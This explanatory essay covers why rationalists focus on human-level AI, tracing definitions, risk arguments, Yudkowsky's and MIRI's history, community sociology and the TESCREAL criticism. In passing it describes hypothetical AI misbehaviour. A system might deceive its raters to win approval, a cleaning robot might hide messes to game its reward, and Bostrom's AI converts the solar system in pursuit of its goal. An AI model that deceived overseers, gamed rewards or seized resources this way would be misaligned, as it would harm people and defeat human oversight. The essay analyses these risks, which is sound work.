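# Why the Rationalist Community Focuses on Human-Level AI Rather Than Current AI Systems

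## The rationalist community and the question it asks about AI

The rationalist community is a movement of people who study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to reason better themselves. It grew up around a group of blogs, chiefly the forum LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Members draw on probability theory, psychology and the theory of knowledge. By "rationality" they mean forming true beliefs and acting in ways that achieve one's goals. Artificial intelligence has been one of their main subjects from the beginning. While most public argument about AI concerned products that people were already using, rationalists mostly asked what would happen if someone built a system as capable as a human being, or much more capable.

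The rationalist community shares many, but not all, of its members with two other movements, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Their causes include global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI. It has historically focused on catastrophic harm from advanced systems, and people disagree about how much else it includes. Of the 542 LessWrong users who answered a question about effective altruism in the forum's 2023 survey, 28% counted themselves members, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. About 16% of respondents who gave a profession worked on AI or studied it. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures give only a rough picture of the readership.

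Outsiders' categories for these people do not quite fit. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, says that effective altruists generally provide the money, while "safetyists" do the research and campaigning. It lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, but he co-founded a research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so by the guide's own definitions he belongs with the safetyists.

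People inside these circles also disagree with one another, and rationalists agree far more on which question to ask about AI than on its answer. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, and most of them had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to. Effective altruists differ too. In a survey of people active across more than ten of the movement's causes, respondents generally rated AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare.

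### The terms

Four terms describe how capable an AI system is, and each sets a different test.

| Term | Meaning | What decides whether a system qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system for a limited range of tasks | How many kinds of task it can do |
| Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it | Range and skill, against ordinary human performance |
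| Transformative AI | AI whose effect on society would be comparable to the industrial revolution | What happens to the world |
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task | Range and skill, against the best humans |

A narrow system can still be powerful. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, could only play Go, but it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

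Definitions of human-level AI vary. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early report by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, uses one from the researchers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The organisers of the February 2026 meeting defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not any employer chose to use it. That definition includes manual jobs such as cutting hair and building, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. Another survey of AI experts defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet that last definition without being able to do manual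 work, and one that did most jobs as well as a typical worker might never make a discovery. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. To assess a claim that AGI is near or already here, readers need to know which definition the speaker is using.

The term "transformative AI" describes a system's effect on society rather than how its abilities compare with people's. Open Philanthropy imagines a system that analyses scientific papers and proposes experiments but has no skill in strategy, persuasion or hacking. If it sped up science enough, it would transform society without being human-level. Conversely, a system that matched people at every intellectual task but cost a thousand times their wages to run would be human-level and might change little.

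Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. This concerns the system's aims, not its skill, so an aligned system can still fail through incompetence. A misaligned system pursues aims that its designers did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By this definition, a disaster that kills millions is not existential if humanity recovers. Permanently losing control of the future may count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, though experts disagree about this. Some of the respondents in February 2026 said that permanent loss of power need not be a catastrophe, provided that whatever came after humanity kept human values.

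### A conditional question

The rationalist community asks what would follow if people built human-level AI. One can study this question without believing that people will build it, or that they will do so soon. Similarly, an engineer can work out which villages a reservoir would flood if its dam broke without predicting that the dam is about to break.

In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, Scott Alexander conceded that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test and that none yet had "humans' flexible, cross-domain intelligence". He still asked what a superintelligence could do, because his argument did not depend on what AI could do in 2016.

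A little notation separates the disputes. Let A stand for "people build human-level AI" and C for "a catastrophe follows from it". Then

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A),

where P(C | A) is the probability of catastrophe given that people do build such AI. Someone who puts A at 20% within some period, and C given A at 25%, should put the chance of this kind of catastrophe in that period at 5%. Most rationalist argument concerns the second factor. When the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a remark that Alexander discusses, he was attacking the first: the thing is too far off to matter. Another critic might expect human-level AI within five years and see no reason why it should be dangerous. The two could arrive at the same low number, and evidence that changed one critic's mind would leave the other unmoved.

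The conditional form does not settle how much attention the question deserves, since a frightening conditional calls for no action if its first half will never come true. It also treats "human-level AI" as one thing, when the phrase covers many possible machines. Open Philanthropy pointed out that losing control of a system would seem to require that the system work as an agent, meaning that it identifies possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and picks one that scores high. A machine that only answered questions would not fit that description. The same report raised the deeper difficulty that narrower AI might change the world so much beforehand that the risks would no longer resemble the ones people had reasoned about. The first objection is weaker now that companies sell their models as agents, but the second still applies to any detailed account of what human-level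 AI would do on arrival.

The machine also differs from the dam in that people decide whether to build it, so what they expect to happen if it is built can affect whether they build it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent LessWrong contributor, reasons this way in his newsletter *AI #196* (2026). He asks how people who build superintelligence would avoid handing power to it, and suggests that if they cannot avoid that without doing something even worse, perhaps they should not build it.

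By late 2026 the comparison with Mars was much less convincing. In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the "AGI era" had begun, although the company did not claim to have built AGI, as Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859, and Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's Claude model. AI systems are still better at some tasks than others, and Mowshowitz still found them "remarkably bad" at writing in the week after the proof.

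### The central questions

"What follows?" is too large to answer in one piece. Rationalists break it into smaller questions, and six of them recur throughout their writing.

- Will people build such AI, and when? Forecasts of the date go by the name "timelines". If the answer is "never", the other five questions lapse; if it is "soon", there is little time to work on them.
- How fast would ability pass through the human range? Rationalists call this passage "takeoff". Alexander imagines computers climbing a scale of intelligence at a steady pace. If the scale puts a wide gap between an average person and Einstein, the computers take fifty years to cross it. If all humans sit close together on the scale, as he thinks the evolutionary record suggests, they cross it in one. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth that would follow if AI systems improved AI systems faster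 and faster.
- What would the system aim at? Open Philanthropy had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. If so, a developer could end up with a system that understood people very well and had the wrong aims.
- Could people correct it? They would have to notice a wrong aim and then change it, or switch the system off. Where they can do both, a wrong aim is a fault like any other.
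- Would a failure leave room for a second attempt? Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they know how it will behave in a limited range of conditions. A highly capable agent would work in all sorts of conditions, and its abilities might change quickly, which makes trial and error a poor method.
- Who would control it? If the system does what someone tells it to do, everything depends on who that is. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic and then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that AI in the hands of rival states might be among the most serious and least studied of the risks.

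The answers depend on one another. If ability rises slowly and people can correct what they build, a wrong aim does limited damage. The worst predictions require several bad answers at once (a wrong aim, a failure to correct it, and no second chance), so a critic can resist them by giving a good answer to just one of the questions. But it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities as if the answers were independent. If each of four bad answers has a 50% chance, the chance of getting all four is about 6% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together. The truth probably lies between the two, because a fast takeoff would make correction harder and a second attempt less likely. Much of the spread between 5% and 95% could come from how strongly people think the bad answers go together.

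### One system, two inquiries

The example of a model that ranks job applications shows how much this question differs from those other researchers ask. A company trains the model on its past hiring decisions, and the model learns to give high scores to applicants who resemble the people the company hired before.

AI ethics is a field of research and advocacy centred on harms from AI in use. A researcher in this field would ask whom software that ranks job applicants harms. Does it rank women below men with the same qualifications? Do applicants know that software has ranked them, and can they appeal? If the ranking is unfair, is the employer responsible, or the firm that sold the software? Records of real applications can answer some of these questions, and the remedy may be better data, a lawsuit or withdrawing the product. Texas Public Radio gives job application systems and facial recognition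 as typical concerns of the field, along with mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the environmental harm from data centres.

A rationalist looking at the same model is likely to notice that the company wanted people who would do the job well, but the training rewarded likeness to earlier hires. This gap has limited effects in a ranking program, which only produces a list. The rationalist would then ask what a gap like that would lead to if the same kind of training produced a system that could plan over months, write its own software and predict how its supervisors would react. This question hardly involves the rejected applicants, who were the whole point of the first inquiry.

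The ethics researcher and the rationalist differ in a similar way over chatbots. Suppose a company trains one on people's ratings of its replies, and the raters like agreeable replies. The ethics researcher looks for users who acted on soothing but false medical advice, and asks what the company owes them and perhaps what it paid the raters. The rationalist focuses on the ratings as a training signal. If training rewards approval, deceiving the raters might be the easiest way for a much more capable system to get it.

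An ethics researcher can check a claim about the hiring model against what happened to actual people, whereas a rationalist has to infer something about a strong system from a weak one. Much of the dispute about the rationalist approach is over that inference. But studying past applications could not reveal a danger that depends on abilities the hiring model lacks. The contrast is also less sharp than the example suggests, because AI ethicists worry about problems much broader than a single faulty product, including autonomous weapons and the concentration of power among technology companies. There is a separate, bitter dispute about which inquiry should come first.

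### Misuse and misalignment

A capable AI system can cause harm through misuse, in which a person directs it towards a harmful end, or through misalignment, in which it pursues an aim that its designers did not intend. Rationalists have mostly cared about misalignment. If a hostile government gets an AI to invent superweapons, Alexander writes, "then the problem is the enemy government, not the AI per se." He wants to know whether there is also reason to fear the AI itself.

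The standard illustrations of misalignment come from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field much of its vocabulary. In one of them, as Open Philanthropy retells it, an AI has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, so it converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing material. The AI pursues exactly the goal it has, which leaves out everything else that people value, so the outcome requires neither a malicious human nor a misunderstanding. Open Philanthropy thought this scenario unlikely but the general pattern worth taking seriously.

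Twelve years after Bostrom's book, the AI model Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the solar system. This is evidence that very hard mathematics does not require the kind of machine Bostrom described. It is a weak test of his conditional, though, because that concerns a system with a single final goal and the power to take whatever would serve it, and Claude had no such power.

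In practice, the two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot for a fraudulent letter and gets one. The chatbot did what its user intended and what its designers had tried to prevent, so whether it was aligned depends on whose intentions count. The hiring model fits neither category well, because nobody set out to use it for harm and it seems strained to say that a ranking program pursues its own aims. A rationalist might call it a small case of misalignment, while an ethics researcher would more likely call it negligence by the people who bought and sold it.

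People distinguish misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. Laws, identity checks and limits on access can reduce misuse but do little about misalignment, since a misaligned system could do harm even if its owner is careful and well-meaning. Progress on alignment does not prevent misuse and may make it worse, because a dictator gains from a system that reliably does what he intends.

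For years the organisations closest to the rationalists concentrated on misalignment. Open Philanthropy observed that military use and social control had not been a major focus for MIRI or for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and added that these risks seemed potentially as important as loss of control. Opinion had shifted by the February 2026 meeting, where 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned very slightly towards less effort. Critics objected that memos recommended to attendees beforehand had argued for this shift. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos stood out. The organisers had asked only where additional effort should go, so a low score does not mean that respondents thought the danger was small.

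The question of control remains even if alignment succeeds. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a debate over what people would do with a superintelligence that tried to do what they intended. He expects very strong pressure to hand decisions over to it, because once it exists, every known alternative looks worse in one way or another. He argues that people should not keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

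## How the focus arose and what sustains it

### From hastening AI to fearing it

The first community to form around the idea of superhuman AI looked forward to it. In the 1990s, transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence, met on internet mailing lists, including one run by a group called the Extropians. The Extropians often discussed the Singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the point when technology produces minds greater than human ones. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the creation of such minds imminent and compared the resulting change to the rise of human life on Earth. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on the Extropians' list, Vinge joined in, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen that month.

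Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come quickly. *Singularitarians* (1999) announced a new mailing list, opened that March, for people who hoped to bring it about "as fast as possible". In August, another Extropian suggested that the times might become too interesting for "monkeys" to survive. Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed in *Re: Singularity?*, apparently meaning to be reassuring. He wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, the code for a self-improving AI and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". Within a decade he was describing much the same sequence of events as a way humanity might die.

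*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), published on New Year's Day 2000, proposed using open-source AI development to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. Yudkowsky told readers that the plan was not speculation, since he intended to spend his life making it real. In May he released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), part of a design for a program that would improve itself. In July, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, to speed up the work.

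At that time he argued that a superintelligence needed no special precautions. If some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence would be clever enough to find out which. If nothing is really right or wrong, a world in which it kills everyone is no worse than any other. Either way, he should build it. The first half of the argument is weak because a machine could work out what is right and have no inclination to do it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

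He gave this position up in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length paper from 2001, Yudkowsky asked whether a mind equal or superior to a human one would benefit the world, and described the design a benevolent one would need. He later wrote that he still did not believe, at a gut level, that the project could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the real change to late 2002, when he went back to his 1997 AI proposals and worked out, as far as their vagueness allowed, what they would have done. He concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He now thought that only a small fraction of possible designs would lead to good outcomes, and that he had been counting on finding one without knowing what it required. From then on, he thought the only safe policy was to refuse to proceed until he knew for certain that it was safe.

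Yudkowsky changed his mind because he reconsidered an argument. No AI system had misbehaved in the meantime. He gave this account six years later, when he had a public position to defend, but the posts from 1999 and 2000 confirm what he says about his earlier views.

### Essays on reasoning

Yudkowsky says his "training as a rationalist" began at the same moment. From 2006 he published essays on reasoning almost daily, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays cover probability, self-deception, evolution and how words mislead people. He wrote them partly so that readers could think about AI risk, because he had come to believe that AI researchers were dismissing the danger through ordinary mistakes in reasoning.

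In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes telling would-be builders of general AI that their designs would end in disaster. Some asked how he could be sure they wouldn't get lucky, and he thought they were treating their own ignorance as a reason for hope. Others told him that if they stopped to work on safety, a less careful project would overtake them. He suspected that losing a race felt real to these people in a way that killing six billion people did not, though he admitted that it is unsafe to say what others are thinking.

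The diagnosis fits some critics better than others. A researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away, or who found Yudkowsky's ideas too vague to judge, was not necessarily making either mistake. One reader complained in the comments that Yudkowsky occupied "a position that is never put to the test".

When LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky's essays became its core reading. People who came to learn to think more clearly found that AI was one of the main examples of a subject where clear thinking mattered. This partly explains why a movement about human reasoning came to concentrate on machines that did not exist. The essays from late 2008 included Yudkowsky's half of a debate with Hanson over how suddenly a self-improving AI would gain ability.

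### Theory without a machine

Nobody had a capable general AI system to study in 2002 or 2009, so researchers at the Singularity Institute could only ask what an ideally rational machine would do and try to prove things about it.

A 2014 paper by Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and others is a good example of the method. Two programs must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each can read the other's code. The paper considers a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When this program meets its own copy, one might expect a stalemate, with each waiting for the other. But let C be the statement that both cooperate, and write □C for "there is a proof of C". If there is a proof of C, both programs will find it and cooperate, so

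□C → C.

The programs' own system of logic can prove this conditional. A system of this kind that proves □C → C also proves C, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. So there is a proof that both programs will cooperate, and both find it and cooperate.

The result does not depend on experiments, and it would hold for programs far more intelligent than any person. But it applies to programs that decide by searching for proofs, whereas AI companies went on to build neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training that adjusts millions or billions of numbers.

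Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised this difficulty in a 2008 comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete design for the AI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build it. Legg's point about design has held up well, since the neural networks that now matter raise problems that few people foresaw at the time. If he was also right about timing, that is a reason to start safety work early, but also to doubt that an early start will be enough.

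The abstract style had started to give way by 2016, when researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper turned the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme with five problems. Engineers could test all five on existing systems, and the paper illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't include protecting vases (side effects), or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none (reward hacking). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or behave badly in a factory after learning its job in an office (a change of conditions). The fifth problem is how people can supervise the robot when they have little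 time to check its work.

Even so, the concern behind the research stayed mostly in informal writing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observed that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. So for roughly twenty years, anyone assessing the central argument had to read blog posts and a few books, with little experimental work to compare them against. People could refine the argument for a long time with few results that could have forced them to revise it, though this does not make the argument wrong.

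### Reaching scientists and governments

Most AI scientists ignored the subject throughout the 2000s. The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and made the dangers of AI its main concern. From 2006 it ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2011 it worked out of four apartments in Berkeley.

Nick Bostrom gave the argument a form that academics could cite. He came from the same circles and had helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but by 2014, when Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, he was a professor at the university. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended the book within a year.

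In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worked on existential risk. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave ten million dollars for grants. Thousands of people signed the letter, but it asked for little that a sceptic about superintelligence would refuse. The accompanying research priorities included legal liability for self-driving cars and the effect of automation on jobs, as well as the control of superintelligent machines. The signatures therefore show that concern about AI had become respectable, but they are poor evidence of how many signatories accepted the rationalists' reasons for it.

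The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, was much blunter. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made the current systems possible. Hinton and Bengio matter most here because they had spent their careers in academic machine learning, not among transhumanists. But the statement gave no reasons, so people could sign it for different ones, and the company heads had businesses that might gain from a reputation for building something so powerful.

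By the end of May 2023, ChatGPT had been on the market for six months. The idea that attention should go to future systems was more than twenty years old, and people had adopted it before anything like ChatGPT existed.

### How new people come to share the focus

Most people who work on AI safety today have probably never read the old mailing lists. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study how the ideas reach them. They describe the people around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examine how this community develops and maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*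 (2026) classifies the study as an ethnography, a description of a group's practices based on close observation.

The study's main finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her future work. She joins a student club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to devote her career to the risks of AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research on the forums in her free time. By then the community has shaped her reading and her choice of career, and many of her colleagues come from it. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's concerns with them.

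In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed explained how the project began. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to these causes through the FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used its money to buy themselves a term free of teaching, and according to Ahmed they saw it as just another grant. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

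Philanthropists had shaped the field long before Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy, whose early report on AI risk disagreed with MIRI on several points, recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and a further $7.7 million in 2020. Grants this large let people work full time on a problem that has no customers, but they also leave those people dependent on a few donors' judgement of what the problem is. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that charities linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships for people working in Congress. He asked which other views of the future this spending was crowding out.

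Insiders describe the recruiting in similar terms and worry about it too. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post for newcomers to this work, gives the usual reasoning that a person who brings two others like himself into the field has doubled his impact, but points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do the research. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. Many of the organisers are not experts in machine learning, and because they want people to start contributing, they have a reason not to dwell on whether the arguments are sound. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that in leaving behind academia's drawbacks they may also have lost some of its strengths.

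LessWrong's rules also favour the existing focus. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and votes from users with high standing count for more. These rules keep out a lot of poor material, but they also give the most influence over what people read to users whose earlier posts the community liked. A newcomer who thinks the focus is mistaken starts with very little influence.

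The definition of AI safety also helps sustain the focus. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found that people often define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. A student who signs up for "AI safety" may therefore adopt the founders' priorities as part of what the term means.

Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. It is certainly useful, but close networks, jargon and a system for training the young do not by themselves discredit a group's beliefs. Particle physicists and molecular biologists have them too, and the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the phrase "epistemic culture" by applying it to those two fields. Physicists, however, can also run experiments, such as those in an accelerator, that can prove them all wrong. The AI safety community had nothing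 comparable for most of its history, so the danger of a monoculture, in which everyone shares the same blind spots, was greater than in physics.

The LessWrong survey cited in *From Paperclips to Bombs* gives some idea of how uniform the community is: 56.5% of respondents worked in computing, 67.1% were atheists and 63.9% accepted consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The share of consequentialists probably matters most to the focus on future AI, because people who compare causes by the size of the outcome will find it easier to put a modest chance of extinction ahead of a certain but smaller harm. Someone who thinks that duties to people suffering now come first could accept all the same factual claims about AI and still choose differently.

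Opinion on the danger itself varies widely. Estimates in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders ranged from 5% to 95%, which suggests that the community doesn't simply teach its members what to think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, in which they were asked open questions and told to give their own views without deferring to others. Asked what mistakes the community had made, they mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, insularity and a lack of independent thought, much as outside critics do. Members do share the belief that the question deserves the attention it gets, and recruitment selects for that belief because people who reject it mostly don't join.

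### The criticism from origins

The best-known attack on the community's history comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who worked on AI safety. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In a 2024 paper, they trace the ambition to build AGI through these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised people. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, whose safety they can test.

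Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to the documents in which AI companies set out which dangers would make them restrict a model. Companies write these documents themselves, without democratic deliberation, and the paper argues that their reasoning about catastrophe, which determines when a company must act, excludes harms to Black people.

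Torres argues that a world in which humans stay as they are might count as an existential catastrophe, if "existential risk" covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential and that potential includes becoming posthuman and filling space with digital minds. Torres told Hendrix that most people who hear the term don't know this. This is a fair warning to readers of some longtermist philosophy. But the fear of AI doesn't depend on that part of the definition, because the death of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe on almost any view.

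In September 2026 Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, published a broader version of the complaint. A thread by the AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene, had set off a public alarm about AI and prompted the article. Its writer called effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, at least in their popular versions, a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and said it gave him pause to find so many of the people who warn about AI in that world. He added that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't mean AI is fine.

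That concession is the standard reply to arguments from origins. A man may check his brakes because of a dream and find them worn. His dream gives nobody else a reason to check, but it isn't evidence that the brakes are sound. Likewise, a critic who shows that the fear of AI came from transhumanism has removed at most one reason for sharing it, and still has to answer the argument.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders follow the quarrel between Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate it, by showing what they have in common. Both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming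 posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years.

The early history supports part of each position. Yudkowsky was a transhumanist both in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and after 2002, when he wanted everyone to stop until they knew it was safe. Transhumanism therefore cannot explain the fear by itself, but it does explain why he took superintelligence seriously when most computer scientists did not. The fear could also arise without transhumanism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance came nearer as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. I. J. Good described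 an intelligence explosion in 1965.

How people came to share a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a hundred people believe something because they all read the same essays, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the essays. A scientist who reached the same conclusion from a different starting point would add more, so Hinton's signature in 2023 is stronger evidence to an outsider than another LessWrong member's would be.

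### Did the warnings help to create the companies?

Some critics charge that the community helped bring about what it feared. An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that opponents of superintelligent AI inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that such AI is achievable and supremely powerful. Torres, whose politics are very different, agrees, arguing that the profit motive explains at most half of what the AI companies do and that without the TESCREAL ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI.

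There is good evidence that the rationalist community influenced DeepMind. Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether to solve safety before building AI, two years before he founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis met Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Summit. Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and may have exaggerated, but Musk, another founder, had been warning the public about superintelligence in the year before OpenAI opened. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had ties to effective altruism.

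It is much harder to show that AI would have developed slowly without these people. Transformer points out that universities did the early work on neural networks, including methods for training them, and says a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, the line of models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI made it in 2018, but someone else would probably have done so soon, because Google's researchers had published the underlying network design the year before. Torres's claim that nobody would be talking about AGI goes too far. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name, already hoped to describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

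The record supports a narrower charge, that the community's warnings helped persuade particular people to found at least two of the leading companies and to aim them at general AI when most of the industry was building more specialized products. This may have brought powerful systems forward by some years, though nobody can measure how many. Some members accept much of the charge, and the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* listed encouraging a race among the community's mistakes. The warnings could still be correct, in which case encouraging a race was a more serious mistake.

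The stated aim of Yudkowsky's plan in January 2000 was to start an AI industry. He had given up that aim by the time founders who had read or argued with him began to achieve it.

### From research to public advocacy

For most of its history, MIRI tried to solve the technical problem before anyone built AI smarter than humans. It changed course during 2023, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication now came first. It also called for an international agreement to halt progress towards such AI until people understood it much better. Yudkowsky had adopted a similar rule for his own work in late 2002.

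Palladium predicts that this will repeat the old mistake. It argues that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies. The essay also criticizes supporters of a slowdown for rarely explaining why going slower would produce better decisions. It makes an exception for Yudkowsky, who wants to wait for advances in human intelligence, an idea he was already promoting in December 2002.

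The prediction about governments deserves to be taken seriously, because the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI responded to a warning about a powerful technology by trying to build it. Yudkowsky's early readers learned that superintelligence was possible and that safety came first, and some of them concluded that they should be the ones to build it safely. MIRI now argues that nobody knows how to build it safely, which makes that conclusion harder to draw, although a government might accept that superintelligence would be powerful and ignore the rest of the argument.

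In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In July 2026 employees made an appeal about the speed of AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

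## Why human-level ability is treated as a threshold

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, which could then design even better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if something else the work needs, such as computing power, runs short.

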